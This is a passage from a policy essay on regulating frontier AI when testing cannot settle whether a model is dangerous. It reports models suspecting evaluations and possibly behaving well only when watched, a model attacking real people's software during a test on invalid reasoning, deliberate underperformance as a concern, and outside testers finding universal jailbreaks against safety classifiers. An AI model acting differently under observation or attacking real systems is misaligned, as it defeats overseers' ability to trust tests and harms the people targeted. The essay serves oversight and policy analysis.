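Developers and officials would normally fill in the third statement with test results, but these are becoming harder to interpret because models often work out that they are being tested. On 2 December, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that some of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In an AISI test of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), a pre-release version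 of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is bad, in the sense that it would sometimes sabotage its users' work. A test catches a bad model 80 percent of the time and never fails a good one. If the model passes, the chance that it is bad falls to

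0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2 percent.

Now suppose that a bad model suspects a test in 96 percent of runs and behaves well whenever it does. It then passes with probability 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.968, and after a pass the chance that the model is bad is

0.1 × 0.968 / (0.1 × 0.968 + 0.9) ≈ 9.7 percent.

The official has learned almost nothing from the pass. Running the test 100 times would help only if the roughly four runs that the model did not suspect were tests included situations in which it would misbehave.

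This is the pessimistic case, and it may be exaggerated. A model can consider whether a situation is a test without believing that it is, and a model that believes it may still act as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a narrower measure from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of transcripts, reviewers connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5, a slightly earlier model. But as cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

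It is not obvious whether a model will do better or worse in a test than in real use. In a study that OpenAI published in November, researchers tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), probably because they guessed wrong about what the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick.

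A model that notices it is being tested can look better or worse than it is. The scores still had some value, because OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use. An official could use the scores to compare K with an earlier model, but not to conclude that K is safe.

Bad test results are more informative than good ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a test, often reasoning that the targets were simulated. Its arguments for this were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if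 the model seems to think that nothing is real. A developer should not be able to dismiss a failed test on the ground that the model had noticed it was being tested.

These findings are all about what a model chooses to do, while the question about K is what it can do. Whether the model notices a test matters less for that question, unless it deliberately performs below its ability. A refusal also leaves open whether the model could have done the task. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. This errs toward overstating the danger, which is the right way to err for a decisive fact.

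Although a law can't stop models from noticing tests, it can require developers to report how often a model suspected it was being tested and, where they can measure it, how its behavior changed when it did. Charnock and colleagues already list test-awareness scores among the facts developers should disclose about models they use internally.

### Safeguards for a danger nobody has confirmed

In May 2025 Anthropic had to choose protections for a model without being able to determine whether it had reached a capability set in the company's policy. The policy grouped protections into levels. Under level 2, Anthropic trained a model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and defended its weights against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 added stronger defenses against misuse and theft, suited to sophisticated attackers who do not work for a government. Anthropic explained that the policy required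 the higher level if a model reached the set capability, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on the relevant tests than Anthropic's previous model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed level 3 safeguards, but could not rule it out, so it applied them as a precaution. The company therefore took on the burden of stricter safeguards instead of leaving the risk to the public.

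In a discussion of the post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a commenter asked how a model that has reached level 3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same, but in the second case the developer is admitting that it does not know whether the model has reached level 3, and it should keep disclosing this until it knows.

Anthropic has kept biological safeguards on its leading general-release models since then, and has sometimes gone further. In April 2026 it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic released the next model as Fable 5, a general-use version that blocked tasks in high-risk areas such as biology, and Mythos 5, a version without those blocks that it offered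 to a small number of trusted partners.

By September the company was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It meets the second, CB-2, if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, that model met CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic held this judgment "with some uncertainty" and gave the general version the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes a similar decision three weeks later.

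In 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections when it could not rule out a capability. That precaution became routine for known weapons, but Anthropic does not seem to have extended it to new ones. In 2026 the company made its best judgment on CB-2 and accepted some remaining doubt. That may have been reasonable, since doubt about a model can be small or large, but outsiders can't tell how much would have been too much. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published in November, the commentator thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 but asked what kind of higher score would have triggered the threshold.

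The evidence about that model was mixed. Graders estimated that reproducing the expert teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. If he is right, a developer could report every result honestly and still fail to recognize the model that crosses the threshold.

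### Refusing waivers and holding back releases

A law could treat decisive facts in four ways.

| Rule | What happens to K if testing cannot settle the question | Where the rule works best |
|---|---|---|
| No waiver | The developer is in breach whatever it writes | Facts that any developer can supply, such as which tests it ran |
| No release until the fact is known | K stays off the market, perhaps forever | Models whose weights the developer wants to publish |
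| Release as if the worst were true | K comes out with safeguards for a model that can help | Models that run on the developer's own servers |
| Outside testing | Independent experts judge K, possibly without a clear answer | Checking the developer's evidence and safeguards |

A rule that allows no waivers demands the impossible when nobody can establish the fact. It would also tempt the developer to write, without evidence, that K cannot help make a weapon.

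That objection is right about the conclusion but not about the evidence. A law can still require developers to disclose, without exception, which tests they ran, the scores, how often the model refused and what they left untested. It would need a separate rule for what happens to the model.

Prohibiting release until the fact is known gives the developer a strong reason to find out. But some questions may never have an answer, so the rule could permanently ban a harmless model. Medical researchers who might have used the model would lose access to it without anyone having to show that it was dangerous. A ban on release also does not stop the developer from using K internally. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely within the company during the later stages of its development, before anyone outside had it.

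A supporter of this rule could reply that a developer can delay general release and still let some people use the model, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview to a few partners. The argument for waiting is much stronger when the developer plans to publish the weights, because it cannot tighten safeguards afterward and users can remove the ones that came with the model. A developer should normally not publish weights while a decisive fact is still unknown.

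### Releasing a model as if the worst were true

Under this rule, the developer may release K but must protect it as if it could help someone make a virus. Anthropic did roughly this in 2025. The rule doesn't require the developer to obtain information it can't get or to delay the release indefinitely.

The weakness of planning for "the worst" is that it has no limit, which is why CEQ gave up worst-case analysis. Precautions against everything imaginable would make a model useless, and even limited ones can block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85 percent to reduce false positives, though it still barred work such as virology and toxicology. The earlier safeguards had presumably stopped a good deal of ordinary research.

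To solve the first problem, the law should require the developer to assume that its model has the next capability on a published list, rather than the worst one anyone can think of. If K clearly meets CB-1 and the evidence on CB-2 is unsettled, the developer would protect K as a CB-2 model and ignore anything beyond that. The presumption should apply only if there is credible evidence that the model may have the capability, as in the 1986 rule.

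False positives are a better objection, but they also make the rule work, because a developer that loses customers over blocked harmless requests has a reason to pay for the trial that might justify removing the blocks. The EU's default for upstream models of unknown compute works the same way. Developers can also narrow the blocks as they learn which requests are harmless, as Anthropic did, and give vetted laboratories fuller access.

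Whether the safeguards work is also a decisive fact, because the rule depends on them. This is easier to investigate than the original question. A tester can spend a month trying to get virus instructions out of K and count how often she succeeds, without anyone growing a virus. If she succeeds easily, the developer cannot claim to be protecting the model as if the worst were true, and should wait.

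### Testing by outsiders

Outside testers are useful because the developer has so much to gain from a reassuring answer. But they cannot use methods that nobody has invented, and K may detect their tests as easily as the developer's. Martino Lena adds that outside experts still grade a model against standards the developer has set, and that better science alone cannot settle what counts as harmful. If the outside testers are also unsure, the legal question remains unresolved.

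The other difficulty is access, because a developer that can choose its testers for each model can leave out the one it expects to be most critical. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Later that month Anthropic released Opus 5.5 after pre-release tests by outside evaluators including METR, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). AISI had a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 for the test with the 96 percent result.

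A law can remove that choice. The European Commission has been able to run its own evaluations of general-purpose models since August 2026, and Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories. To answer her point about standards, the regulator would have to set the threshold and decide how to count refusals before anyone sees the scores.

Outsiders have been most clearly useful in testing safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests. The government testers found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards on many different requests, and the findings helped strengthen the protections. This testing made the models safer without requiring anyone to know how dangerous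 they were. A legislature with limited money for outside testing should probably spend it on testing safeguards first and capabilities second.
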